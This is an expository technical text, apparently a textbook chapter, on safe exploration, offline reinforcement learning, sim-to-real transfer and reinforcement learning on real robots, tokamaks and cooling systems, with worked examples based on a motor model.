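Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the models the agent considers possible. They explain that knowing some way back exists is not enough, because if either of two routes could be the only one, the agent may not know which to take. A list of safe states and actions is also not enough, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not if the agent repeats it forever.

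Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) achieves similar guarantees with less computation when transitions are deterministic.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the approach on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain each method removed in 15,000 steps.

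| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution can therefore help exploration when traps are common, although the strictest safety requirement did not lead to the most learning. The rover had an advantage over the motor learner because it started with a rough map and could measure slopes from a distance. The motor learner can't find out what Fast would do to a Warm motor by running it on Slow. The definition also leaves out harm that doesn't prevent a return, such as a robot injuring someone on its way home.

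### Asking a mentor

An agent can also leave risky choices to someone who knows the environment better. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the harm they fear.

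Vanessa Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for environments with finitely many states. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, her agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can eventually do better than the mentor. For example, suppose the mentor always runs a Warm motor Slow and runs a Cool motor Fast on one step in ten. The agent can then learn the optimal policy without ever breaking the motor.

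Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. They assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. The agent asks a mentor for help when it reaches a state unlike those it knows. Over T steps, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than T, so it performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Regret compares the agent with the mentor from the same initial state, so it includes any reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

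Under this guarantee, the regret still grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the average regret per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four million times as many when n = 10. The agent is also not guaranteed to surpass its mentor. If the mentor always runs the motor Slow, the agent may end up with a value of 10 instead of 15.5.

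Some other methods let a human veto dangerous actions instead of choosing the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues accept that this interferes less with a successful agent, but point out that the human must recognize the danger. A mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and then fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. In some settings, a trusted policy can take the human's place. For example, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious fallback policy that must be safe from the beginning.

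### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

An agent that has tried an action many times without harm may still not know that it is safe. Suppose an action fails with probability q on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1/1,000, this falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

An engineer needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a failure rate of q, the number is about 3/q, so ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million trials. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700. Even an action with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 3,000 trials.

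These numbers are for one action in one state. Testing 10 actions in each of 10,000 states separately would take 300 million trials, or about nine and a half years at one trial per second. Generalizing between similar states can reduce the number of trials, provided those states carry similar risks.

A learning algorithm may also not need to detect such failures to find a near-optimal policy. Suppose running a Cool motor Fast breaks it once in 1,000 times, with a reward of −10, and otherwise has the usual outcomes. Under the optimal policy, the motor lasts about 2,000 steps on average. But the value of the Cool state falls only from 15.5 to about 15.36, because a discount factor of 0.9 gives little weight to losses so far ahead. Fast is still the best choice for a Cool motor, so an algorithm guaranteed to find a policy within 0.1 of the best can do so without ever detecting the risk. If the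 owner cares about breakage for other reasons, the reward has to include a larger penalty for it.

A risk that looks small per step can also be large over a machine's lifetime. A motor whose speed is set once a second, and which breaks on average once in 1,000 steps, lasts about 17 minutes on average. To have a 95% chance of surviving a year, it must break less than about once in 600 million steps. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58 years of operation without a failure. Running 58 motors for a year without a failure would also work if the motors are identical and the test conditions match those of later use.

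## Learning from logs and simulators instead of live trials

When one failure could wreck a machine, engineers can train a policy in a simulator or on logs of past operation. Training on logs is called offline reinforcement learning. The logs contain samples from the real transition function p, but only for actions taken in the past. A simulator can return a next state for any action, though its transition probabilities are only approximately right.

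### Why Q-learning overrates actions missing from the log

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from a log. But its target takes the maximum over every action in the next state, including actions that never appear in the log, and no sample corrects the estimates for those actions.

If the log never records an action in a given state, a table keeps the starting value for that state and action. A starting value of zero is harmless if the other actions are worth more than zero, but if every reward is negative, the untried action looks best. With a neural network, the estimate depends on what the network has fitted for other states and actions.

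Suppose operators ran a Cool motor sometimes Slow and sometimes Fast, but always ran a Warm motor Slow. A program fits a very simple function to their log, in which Q is the sum of one number for the state and one for the speed. It computes the average Q-learning target for each logged pair, refits the function, and repeats. Starting from zero, the estimates converge to these values:

| State, action | In the log? | True value | Estimate |
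|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, Slow | Yes | 14.95 | 19 |
| Cool, Fast | Yes | 15.5 | 20 |
| Warm, Slow | Yes | 14.5 | 19 |
| Warm, Fast | No | −10 | 20 |

The function fits the log perfectly, since all three logged estimates equal their average targets. But because Fast is worth 1 more than Slow for a Cool motor, the function also adds 1 for Fast when the motor is Warm. The false 20 then enters the targets for other pairs, so their estimates are also too high. The resulting policy always runs Fast and is really worth about −4.5 from Cool, and adding more entries of the same kind to the log would not change this.

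### Pessimism

A badly covered action can cause errors even if it appears in the log. Chen and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. The average reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the log has 999 trials of action 1 and one of action 2. The average for action 1 will be very close to 1, but the single reward from action 2 will exceed it about 16% of the time. A learner that picks the action with the higher average will then choose wrongly, and a million more trials of action 1 would barely change how often this happens.

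The remedy is pessimism, which means rating each action near the bottom of the range that the data allow. A suitable score, called a lower confidence bound, is

average reward − √( 2 ln(4A/δ) / n )

where A is the number of actions, n is the number of trials of this action, and δ is a small permitted probability of error. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is 2.96 for action 2 and 0.09 for action 1. Action 2 now wins only if its single reward is above about 3.9, which happens roughly once in 18,000 logs.

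This is nearly the optimistic score used for exploration, with the sign of the second term reversed. Optimism relies on new trials to correct overrated actions, and learning from a log allows none.

Pessimism limits the loss from choosing a suboptimal action, provided every average is within its penalty of the true value. Let b* be the penalty for the best action. The best action's true value is then at most its score plus 2b*. The chosen action has a score at least as high, and its true value is at least its score. The loss is therefore at most 2b*, or about 0.19 in the example, and this bound depends only on the amount of data on the best action.

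VI-LCB, a pessimistic version of value iteration, extends this to many states. It estimates p by counting and repeats the update

Q(s,a) ← max{ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − b(s,a), 0 }

for rewards between 0 and 1. The penalty b(s,a) is roughly 1/((1−γ)√n), or smaller if the values of the possible next states differ little. For a pair that is missing from the log, the penalty covers the whole range of values, so the estimate falls to 0, the lowest possible value. The motor's lowest possible total is −10, so the same rule would value running a Warm motor Fast at −10, which happens to be correct.

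Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final estimates are no higher than the chosen policy's true value. An engineer can therefore use them as a cautious forecast before running the machine, provided the machine still behaves as it did when the log was made.

### How much a log must cover

How well a log covers the optimal policy depends on the coverage coefficient

C* = max over (s,a) of d*(s,a) / d_log(s,a)

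Here d*(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, and d_log(s,a) is the share of log entries for that pair. Pairs that appear in neither count as zero. C* is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the log matches the optimal policy exactly.

Starting from Cool, the motor's optimal policy spends 55% of its discounted time running Fast when Cool and 45% running Slow when Warm. If an operator ran a Cool motor Fast on one step in ten and a Warm motor always Slow, each of these two state-action pairs would make up one entry in eleven in a long log. C* would then be 0.55 × 11, or about 6. The log doesn't have to include broken motors, because the optimal policy never runs a Warm motor Fast.

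VI-LCB finds a policy within ε of the best from about

SC* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

logged transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. It doesn't need to know C*, and the bound holds for every ε. Chi and colleagues give a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

This is the rate for a generative model with C* in place of A, the number of actions. With ten actions and a log from a near-expert, the learner needs about a tenth as much data as it would with a generative model. With the operator's log for the motor, where C* is about 6 and there are only two actions, it needs about three times as much. The comparison makes the log look slightly better than it is, because the offline guarantee covers the average over a set of starting states, whereas the generative-model guarantee covers every state.

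C* can also overstate the difficulty. If a log covers all state-action pairs equally and the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state, C* is close to SA, which would make the sample requirement grow like S²A. A refined version of C* caps d* at 1/S, so it is at most A for such a log, and the requirement returns to the generative-model rate.

Q-learning can use the same kind of penalty. Chen and colleagues' bound for a basic pessimistic version is SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²), which is 10,000 times as large when γ = 0.99.

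If the log lacks an action that the optimal policy takes, C* is infinite, and no method can make up for the missing data. The cautious operator's log contains only Slow, so it fits both the ordinary motor and a fragile one that breaks with a reward of −10 as soon as it runs Fast. Slow falls 5.5 short of the optimal value on the ordinary motor, and Fast falls 20 short on the fragile one. A pessimistic learner picks Slow, and its value stays at 10 however long the log is.

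### Offline learning with neural networks

Counting trials doesn't work for camera images, because almost every image is new. Conservative Q-learning (CQL, 2020) adds a term to the training loss that lowers the highest Q estimates in each state and raises those of logged actions. If the network is flexible enough to treat a Warm motor separately, this term lowers the estimate for running it Fast, and no log entry raises it again.

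Implicit Q-learning (IQL, 2021) never evaluates an action outside the log. It estimates the value of a state from the logged actions alone, but gives more weight to errors where the estimate is too low. Suppose a log contains Slow and Fast equally often for a Cool motor, with values of 14.95 and 15.5. An ordinary average would be about 15.2. If estimates that are too low count nine times as much as estimates that are too high, the result is about 15.4, close to the maximum. The policy then imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

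Later methods model the logged behavior in more detail. Flow Q-learning (2025) trains one network to imitate the logged actions, even when operators took very different actions in the same state. A second network picks actions with high Q values while staying close to the first. More data doesn't always help. Seohong Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that standard offline methods stopped improving on long, complex tasks even with datasets of up to a billion transitions. Methods that bootstrapped over fewer, longer steps scaled better, which suggests that errors build up along the chain of estimates.

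### Training in a simulator

A simulator avoids the coverage problem, and model-free methods can run on it unchanged. Q-learning and policy gradients need only the next states it produces, so they can use a physics program that is too complicated to write out as a table of probabilities.

Simulated samples are easy to collect. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company's account of training its humanoid robot, describes thousands of virtual robots running in parallel and collecting years of experience in a few hours. But extra samples only bring a policy closer to the best one for the simulator. By the simulation lemma, that policy can still do badly on the real robot if the simulator's probabilities are wrong.

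One way to reduce the gap is system identification, which means measuring the machine and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Open Ant* for a 1.2 kg four-legged robot with eight motors. They calculated the motors' damping from the manufacturer's data. To measure stiffness, they pushed one leg down on a kitchen scale in small steps and read off the force. To measure friction, they tilted a plate of the floor material with the robot on it and obtained a coefficient of 0.6, which means the robot starts to slide at about 31 degrees. They also found that the cheaper of two motor types responded one time step late, a delay they had not yet added to the simulator.

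Domain randomization deals with the remaining uncertainty by varying the simulator's parameters between runs during training, so that the policy has to work for all of them. Take the earlier cart, which a push of size a moves to position ka, with a reward of −(ka − 1)². If the engineer knows only that k is between 1 and 3, training at k = 2 gives a push of 0.5. Training on k = 1 and k = 3 equally often gives a push of 0.4. The average reward over those two carts is −0.20 for the 0.4 push and −0.25 for the 0.5 push. If k really is 2, however, the 0.4 push earns −0.04 and the 0.5 push earns 0. A policy that can push again based on where the cart stopped can do better, because that position and the size of the first push determine k.

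Figure gave each virtual robot different physical properties and exposed it to varied terrain, slips and shoves. The company then ran the same network on ten real robots without further training. A fast feedback loop on each robot also corrected the motors' torque, so the result was not due to randomization alone. The account doesn't include how often the robots fell, so their reliability is hard to judge.

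### How policies exploit a simulator's errors

Training searches for the behavior that earns the most reward in the simulator, and sometimes that behavior exploits a mistake in the simulated physics. In early experiments with the Open Ant, policies learned to jitter the robot's feet very rapidly. The simulated robot slid forward and earned a high reward, but the real one could not move this way. Planners exploit errors in learned models in the same way, although in this case people had written the simulator.

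Lupu and colleagues fixed the problem by sending rapid motor commands to the simulated robot and adjusting the softness and damping of the simulated contact until the robot no longer slid along the ground. This method works for an exploit that someone has already seen.

They then trained 2,304 policies in the improved simulator, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, without domain randomization. They picked ten with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm per second and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, so the simulator captured the main features of the robot. But the policy that was best in simulation ranked sixth on the real robot. An engineer who can test only one policy would choose the one with the highest simulated score, and that score is more likely to have been inflated by simulator errors when there are more policies to choose from.

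### Plasma control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. It uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The controller has to adjust the currents in the machine's coils within milliseconds.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, explain why unrestricted trial and error is unacceptable on such a machine. Stretching the plasma vertically improves confinement but makes it unstable, so any small vertical movement grows exponentially unless the controller counteracts it. If control fails, electromagnetic forces can threaten the machine's structure. Of 251 discharges (single runs of the machine), 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical movement caused 77% of these disruptions. A learner that tried coil voltages at random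 would very likely lose the plasma even more often.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained in a simulator to command all the control coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, then compiled the trained policy into a program fast enough for real-time use, according to the review *Plasma Control*. On the real machine, the policy produced several plasma shapes and kept two separate plasmas going at once.

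Others have since taken the same approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a controller in a simulator to work directly from magnetic measurements, without first calculating the plasma's shape. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 researchers had demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning on five tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U.

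On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator built from physical equations and data from past discharges. The policy then took over vertical control in more than ten real discharges and kept the plasma stable while it was active. In seven representative discharges, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, which was about as accurate as the existing controller but took less effort from the coils. To compensate for inaccuracies in the simulator, such as a simulated coil that pushes slightly harder than the real one, they added a correction that grows for as long as an error persists. The policy controlled only vertical position, and only during part of each discharge.

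Adishchev and colleagues tackle a harder task, so far only in simulation. Their controller starts with a small plasma that rests against the inner wall, raises its current, and moves it into a "diverted" shape, which the magnetic field holds away from the wall. During training, a policy could earn a fairly good reward by leaving the plasma against the wall, so they added a bonus for every step after the plasma reached the diverted shape. Failed attempts used only computing time. The team tested the finished controller on 1,024 simulated targets.

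| Target current | Reached the diverted shape | Still diverted at the end (1.2 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 28% |

They believe many of the high-current targets are infeasible without external heating. That doesn't obviously explain why about a quarter of the attempts at lower currents failed to last. Such a controller can already help engineers design a discharge, but it fails far too often to be used unsupervised on a real machine.

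In PACMAN, a framework from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University, people set the goals and machine learning makes the split-second decisions. gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) reports successful tests in five experiments on a real fusion device. Controllers can also be trained offline. Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026) describes RL4F, a benchmark from the University of Hong Kong and Carnegie Mellon University for evaluating offline-trained plasma controllers without a tokamak.

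### The case for simulation, and what is hard to simulate

The roboticist Kyle Vedder argued in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026) that robots will learn much as language models do. Developers first train a language model to imitate large amounts of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Vedder argues that imitation alone leaves a model prone to confident mistakes, because it never acts on its own answers and gets feedback on the results. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome, so a model that can't recover from an early mistake scores poorly.

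He thinks robot learning is still at the imitation stage and is short of data, since there is no internet-sized collection of recorded robot movements. Developers now improve reliability by having people correct the robot's mistakes, which he considers impractical for every new task. He therefore expects them to reproduce real situations in a conventional physics simulator, train a policy there by reinforcement learning, and transfer it back to the robot. He cites GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots on basic tasks without task-specific training, as evidence that the imitation stage is working.

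The difficulty of real practice supports his view. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that real attempts take time, equipment and often people to reset the scene, and that a failure can damage objects or leave the robot unable to continue. But the comparison with language models is weakest for the transition function. A simulator can get a robot's next state wrong because that state depends on friction, contact and the condition of the robot's parts, whereas text involves no physics to simulate.

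Lupu and colleagues saw all of these change while the robot was learning. Its feet wore through until the researchers fitted protective socks. Walking on a wooden floor produced fine dust, which changed the friction. In a stress test under a heavy load, a knee motor on the cheaper version of the robot reached 72 °C and shut down after about 30 minutes. A simulated motor without a temperature variable would hold the same load forever, so training on it would not teach a policy to let the motor rest.

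Once engineers know about such effects, they can add them to a simulator, for example by making temperature a state variable or using domain randomization to cover a range of friction. Lupu and colleagues note that earlier successes with complex physical systems, including plasma control, often relied on experts to choose which effects to simulate. Vedder's approach could therefore work well for tasks whose physics engineers understand, but still miss a fault nobody thought to include, such as a hole in a robot's foot.

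## What happens when the samples come from real machines

When a robot learns from its own movements, its designers don't have to predict how its feet will wear out, because its samples reflect the wear. But samples from hardware are slow and costly to collect. The robots described here learned mostly by model-free methods, though they differed greatly in how much prior knowledge they were given.

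### Learning to walk in an hour

Besides testing simulator-trained policies, Lupu and colleagues had the Open Ant, a robot whose parts cost about $2,200, learn to walk on the floor from scratch. An overhead camera tracks a marker on the robot's body, and the reward at each step is the distance the robot has moved in a target direction. When the robot leaves a circle of 30 cm radius, the target direction turns back towards the center. The robot therefore walks back and forth, and nobody has to carry it to a starting point. At each step the agent receives 24 numbers, which describe the joints, the body's motion and the target direction relative to the robot's heading.

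One of the two algorithms was SARSA(λ), which is SARSA with eligibility traces. It needs a short list of actions to compare, so the researchers designed eight half-second leg movements, modeled on how animals and other four-legged robots walk. To estimate a movement's value, the program laid 192 overlapping grids over the sensor readings, found the cell in each grid that contained the current readings, and added up those cells' weights. It picked a random movement about a quarter of the time.

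The other algorithm was SAC, which sets the positions of all eight joints every 0.12 seconds. The robot moved at random for the first 2,000 steps, about four minutes, before SAC began to learn. The software's default is 5,000 steps, but Lupu and colleagues shortened this phase because random movements could damage the robot.

Each algorithm had five 80-minute runs. All five SARSA(λ) runs reached a slow but competent walk within about an hour, or some 7,200 decisions. The robot averaged 2 to 4 cm per second, including its random movements, so it took four to eight seconds to cover its own width. By the end of every SAC run, the robot walked steadily, and so did a $500 version with weaker motors. The SAC policies moved the robot more, and the experimenters had to stop more often to free it from its cables.

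Both algorithms are model-free, since neither estimated how the robot responds to commands, and both learned their policies from scratch. But SARSA(λ) had considerable help. It used the hand-designed movements, and the researchers chose its settings by testing 100 combinations in the simulator, with ten random seeds each. SAC had less help, mainly limits on how far each joint could turn.

### Learning precise tasks from demonstrations and corrections

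Robot arms had learned just as quickly two years earlier, with some human help. In *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, arms learned to insert a circuit board, route a cable and move an object after an average of 25 to 50 minutes of training per policy. The algorithm is model-free, and because it is off-policy, it can learn from human demonstrations as well as the robot's own attempts.

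In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added live corrections. In their method, HIL-SERL, a person usually gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and then watches the robot practice. When the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from, the person takes over with a 3D mouse. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from the robot's recent experience. The table compares HIL-SERL with a policy trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data.

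| Task | Hours of training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |

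The Jenga task used 30 demonstrations and no live corrections, because a person could not usefully correct the whip while it was moving. HIL-SERL also started with a network already trained to recognize images. For tasks that involved contact, a separate controller limited the robot's commands to make exploration safer.

Newer methods use far more prior knowledge. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) use a VLA built by their company, Physical Intelligence. They train it on one to ten hours of task demonstrations and then freeze it. A smaller network compresses the VLA's internal signals into a short list of numbers, the RL token, which serves as the state for a small actor and critic. The actor receives the VLA's proposed movement and learns to edit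 it, with a penalty for changing it too much. The learning is still model-free, but the robot explores close to a policy that already works fairly well.

With 400 to 1,000 practice episodes per task, the method let the robot do the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. It raised success at driving a small screw from 20% to 65%. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports a median of 66 control steps after training, or about 1.3 seconds. The original VLA took 228 steps, and people operating the robot by remote control took 146. The robot had learned to press and wiggle the connector when it didn't go in at once, which none of the demonstrations showed.

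HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task from the same amount of data, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the length of the task. The robot receives a reward only at the end, and the hardest part of their tasks lasts 250 to 1,000 control steps, so a critic that bootstraps from one step to the next needs many updates to carry the reward back to the beginning. The RL-token policy chooses ten steps at a time, which leaves only 25 to 100 decisions. But Luo and colleagues had trained similar insertions successfully, so the failure may also depend on details such as the control rate of 50 steps per second.

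### Longer tasks and larger fleets

RECAP, an earlier Physical Intelligence method, trains the entire VLA instead of a small addition to it. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the target task. The robots then practice the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator takes over during some attempts to correct mistakes.

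A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success, using Monte Carlo evaluation with a reward of −1 per step and a large penalty for failure. If it predicts 100 remaining steps, and 20 steps later it predicts 70, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction, so its actions have an advantage of 10. The program marks actions whose advantage is above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, and trains the VLA to reproduce all of them along with their marks. The robot then uses the VLA to generate actions marked positive. This way it can use failed attempts without imitating them. RECAP is model-free because the second network predicts only how long success will take.

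Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. It also roughly halved the failure rate. One robot system made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. Human corrections contributed to these results, so they don't show how much trial and error achieved by itself. In an experiment with T-shirts and shorts that used no corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts each, on four robots, raised successes per hour by 50%.

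Progress was less steady when robots assembled boxes. Each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports an experiment in which up to 96 two-armed robots shared one policy. The full fleet trained on one of the five tasks, packing a phone and four accessories into a box, which took two to three minutes. The robots started with a VLA that already had a 79.2% success rate after training on demonstrations and corrections. From then on, people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

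The program trains the policy to imitate successful attempts, and uses failures to choose which parts of those attempts to train on more often. It takes up to three seconds of observations from just before a failure, finds similar moments in the successful attempts, and gives extra training on what the robots did there. After training with 96 robots, the policy succeeded in 98.3% of 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time. The sample of 120 trials is small, and its two failures are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%.

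Although this method has no value function and resembles imitation learning, it is closely related to the policy gradient. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every failed attempt by zero and raises the probability of the actions in successful ones. The paper proves that imitating the current policy's successes moves the weights in the same average direction. Neither method needs an estimate of p.

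The proof covers a single small update on fresh data, and in practice the policy did not always improve. With 16 robots the success rate rose to 86.7%, but it fell to 64.2% when the program imitated successes without using failures to choose among them. With eight robots, even the full method left the policy worse than it was at the start. Each robot practiced for the same length of time in every experiment, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The gain from 96 robots may therefore have come from the extra attempts, the greater variety of machines, or both.

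### Resets, faults and supervision

A textbook agent can start a new episode immediately. When Physical Intelligence trained the Ethernet policy, two hours of work produced 15 minutes of robot data, and resets and other overhead took the rest. In a nearly eight-hour run with 96 robots, about 65 were working at any one time, except during a lunch break. The fleet completed 24 attempts per minute, and people had to label and reset every one.

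Faults were common but took much less time. That run had 30, on 22 robots, from causes such as lost network connections, flat batteries and faulty joints. They took up 1.3% of the robots' time because the other robots kept working. If every fault had stopped the entire fleet for ten minutes, the robots would have collected about a quarter fewer attempts.

The Open Ant needed few resets because Lupu and colleagues chose a task and a body that rarely let it get stuck. Its legs can't hit each other, and its motors are larger than they need to be. With the full range of its knees, it can even walk after rolling onto its back, though the SAC runs used a much narrower range. Theorists often assume that an agent can always return to any state it has left, and this design nearly met that assumption. The assumption failed when a leg snapped during one run, possibly because a screw was missing. The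 researchers repaired it within ten minutes and continued the run. They had already reinforced several other parts after earlier breakages.

Continuous supervision is harder to scale. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules instead of a person to correct the robot. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the path of a single demonstration, the program steers it back. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. After eight minutes of training, this method succeeded in all 50 tests of inserting a USB plug, compared with 20 successes for SERL, which was given 20 demonstrations. It also needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. In these comparisons, the objects always started in the same place, which suits rules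 based on one path. People still labeled the results. Gao and colleagues caution that although fewer interventions can reduce costs, withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

### Delays, heat and wear

In an MDP, the state doesn't change while the agent is choosing an action, but a real robot keeps moving. Lupu and colleagues kept each step the same length, so a slow computer left less time between a motor command and the next sensor reading. The same command could then appear to have a smaller effect. They found that learning performance could vary with the computer they used.

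In the 96-robot experiment, remote servers chose the actions. If a robot's control program crashed and restarted, an action meant for the old program could arrive after the restart. The system discarded such actions because the robot would otherwise have moved according to an outdated observation. The training data would also have paired the action with the wrong state, without any error message.

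Heat causes a different problem. Lupu and colleagues calculated that each knee on the cheaper Open Ant needs 0.54 newton-meters of torque to support the robot on two legs. Its motors are rated for only 0.28 and run hot even in normal walking. The 24 numbers that the agent receives don't include motor temperature, so the agent can't tell a hot motor that is about to shut down from a cool one. In the running example, this would merge Cool and Warm into one state. An agent that had to choose a single speed for both would do best to run Slow forever, which is worth 10 instead of 15.5. The Open Ant can report its motor temperatures, so researchers can add them to the state.

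Some faults are harder to represent in this way. Brief communication failures kept interrupting the Open Ant's long runs until the researchers used an oscilloscope to trace them to a power plug, which was probably losing contact as the robot shook.

Convergence proofs also assume that p stays the same, but the Open Ant's feet wore down and dust collected on the floor. SARSA(λ) used a fixed step size that moved each estimate about 2% of the way to its target, which lets the estimates follow slow changes. Steps of 1/n would respond less and less. SAC's replay buffer holds a million transitions, or about 33 hours of walking, so an 80-minute run never discards its earliest samples, even if they no longer describe the robot.

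During learning on the robot, the reward also occasionally fell to nearly zero and later recovered. Lupu and colleagues don't know why. They saw the same thing in the simulator, where nothing wears out, so changes in the hardware can't be the whole explanation.

### Measuring the reward

The Open Ant's camera works well as a source of reward because the goal is a distance, which a camera can measure directly. The units can still matter, because at 3 cm per second the robot moves about 0.004 meters per step, and SAC's bonus for unpredictable actions can easily outweigh such a small reward. SAC learned poorly on the robot until the researchers multiplied the reward by a larger factor. They settled on 100.

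For tasks such as inserting a memory card, HIL-SERL trains a classifier to recognize success in camera images. A person first operates the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate.

This may not be enough if the program checks many images per attempt. If the classifier mistakes failure for success in 1% of images, independently, an attempt with 100 images has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Real errors are more likely to recur in particular positions, which can be worse because a learning robot may find such a position and keep returning to it. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples when they find errors of this kind.

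A person who labels each attempt can judge things that are hard to detect automatically, but the label may also reflect the person's help. Luo and colleagues warn against long human takeovers that repeatedly end in success, because these takeovers make the value estimates too high. Presumably, the estimates for the robot's earlier states then include successes that the robot could not have achieved alone.

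A robot can learn the wrong behavior when its sensors cover only part of what the designer cares about. A hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh described an example on Twitter in 2018, though it is only an anecdote. To teach a robot vacuum cleaner to avoid obstacles, the hobbyist rewarded it for speed and penalized it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back and so was not penalized for collisions there.

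Amin and colleagues tested the effect of a stricter label more carefully. They laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which their starting policy often folded it incorrectly, for example with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without new demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. If the raters had ignored the collar, their labels would not have trained the robot to position it correctly.

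### Cooling buildings

Reinforcement learning has also controlled cooling systems in working buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Jerry Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The learned controllers cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The main difficulties included learning from the facilities' existing data, keeping within operating limits, and evaluating the results. Evaluation is hard because energy use also depends on the weather and on how many people or computers are in the building, so different controllers can't be compared under identical conditions.

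These results are from 2022, and there is still little evidence of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that reports from real deployments have not kept pace with the algorithms.

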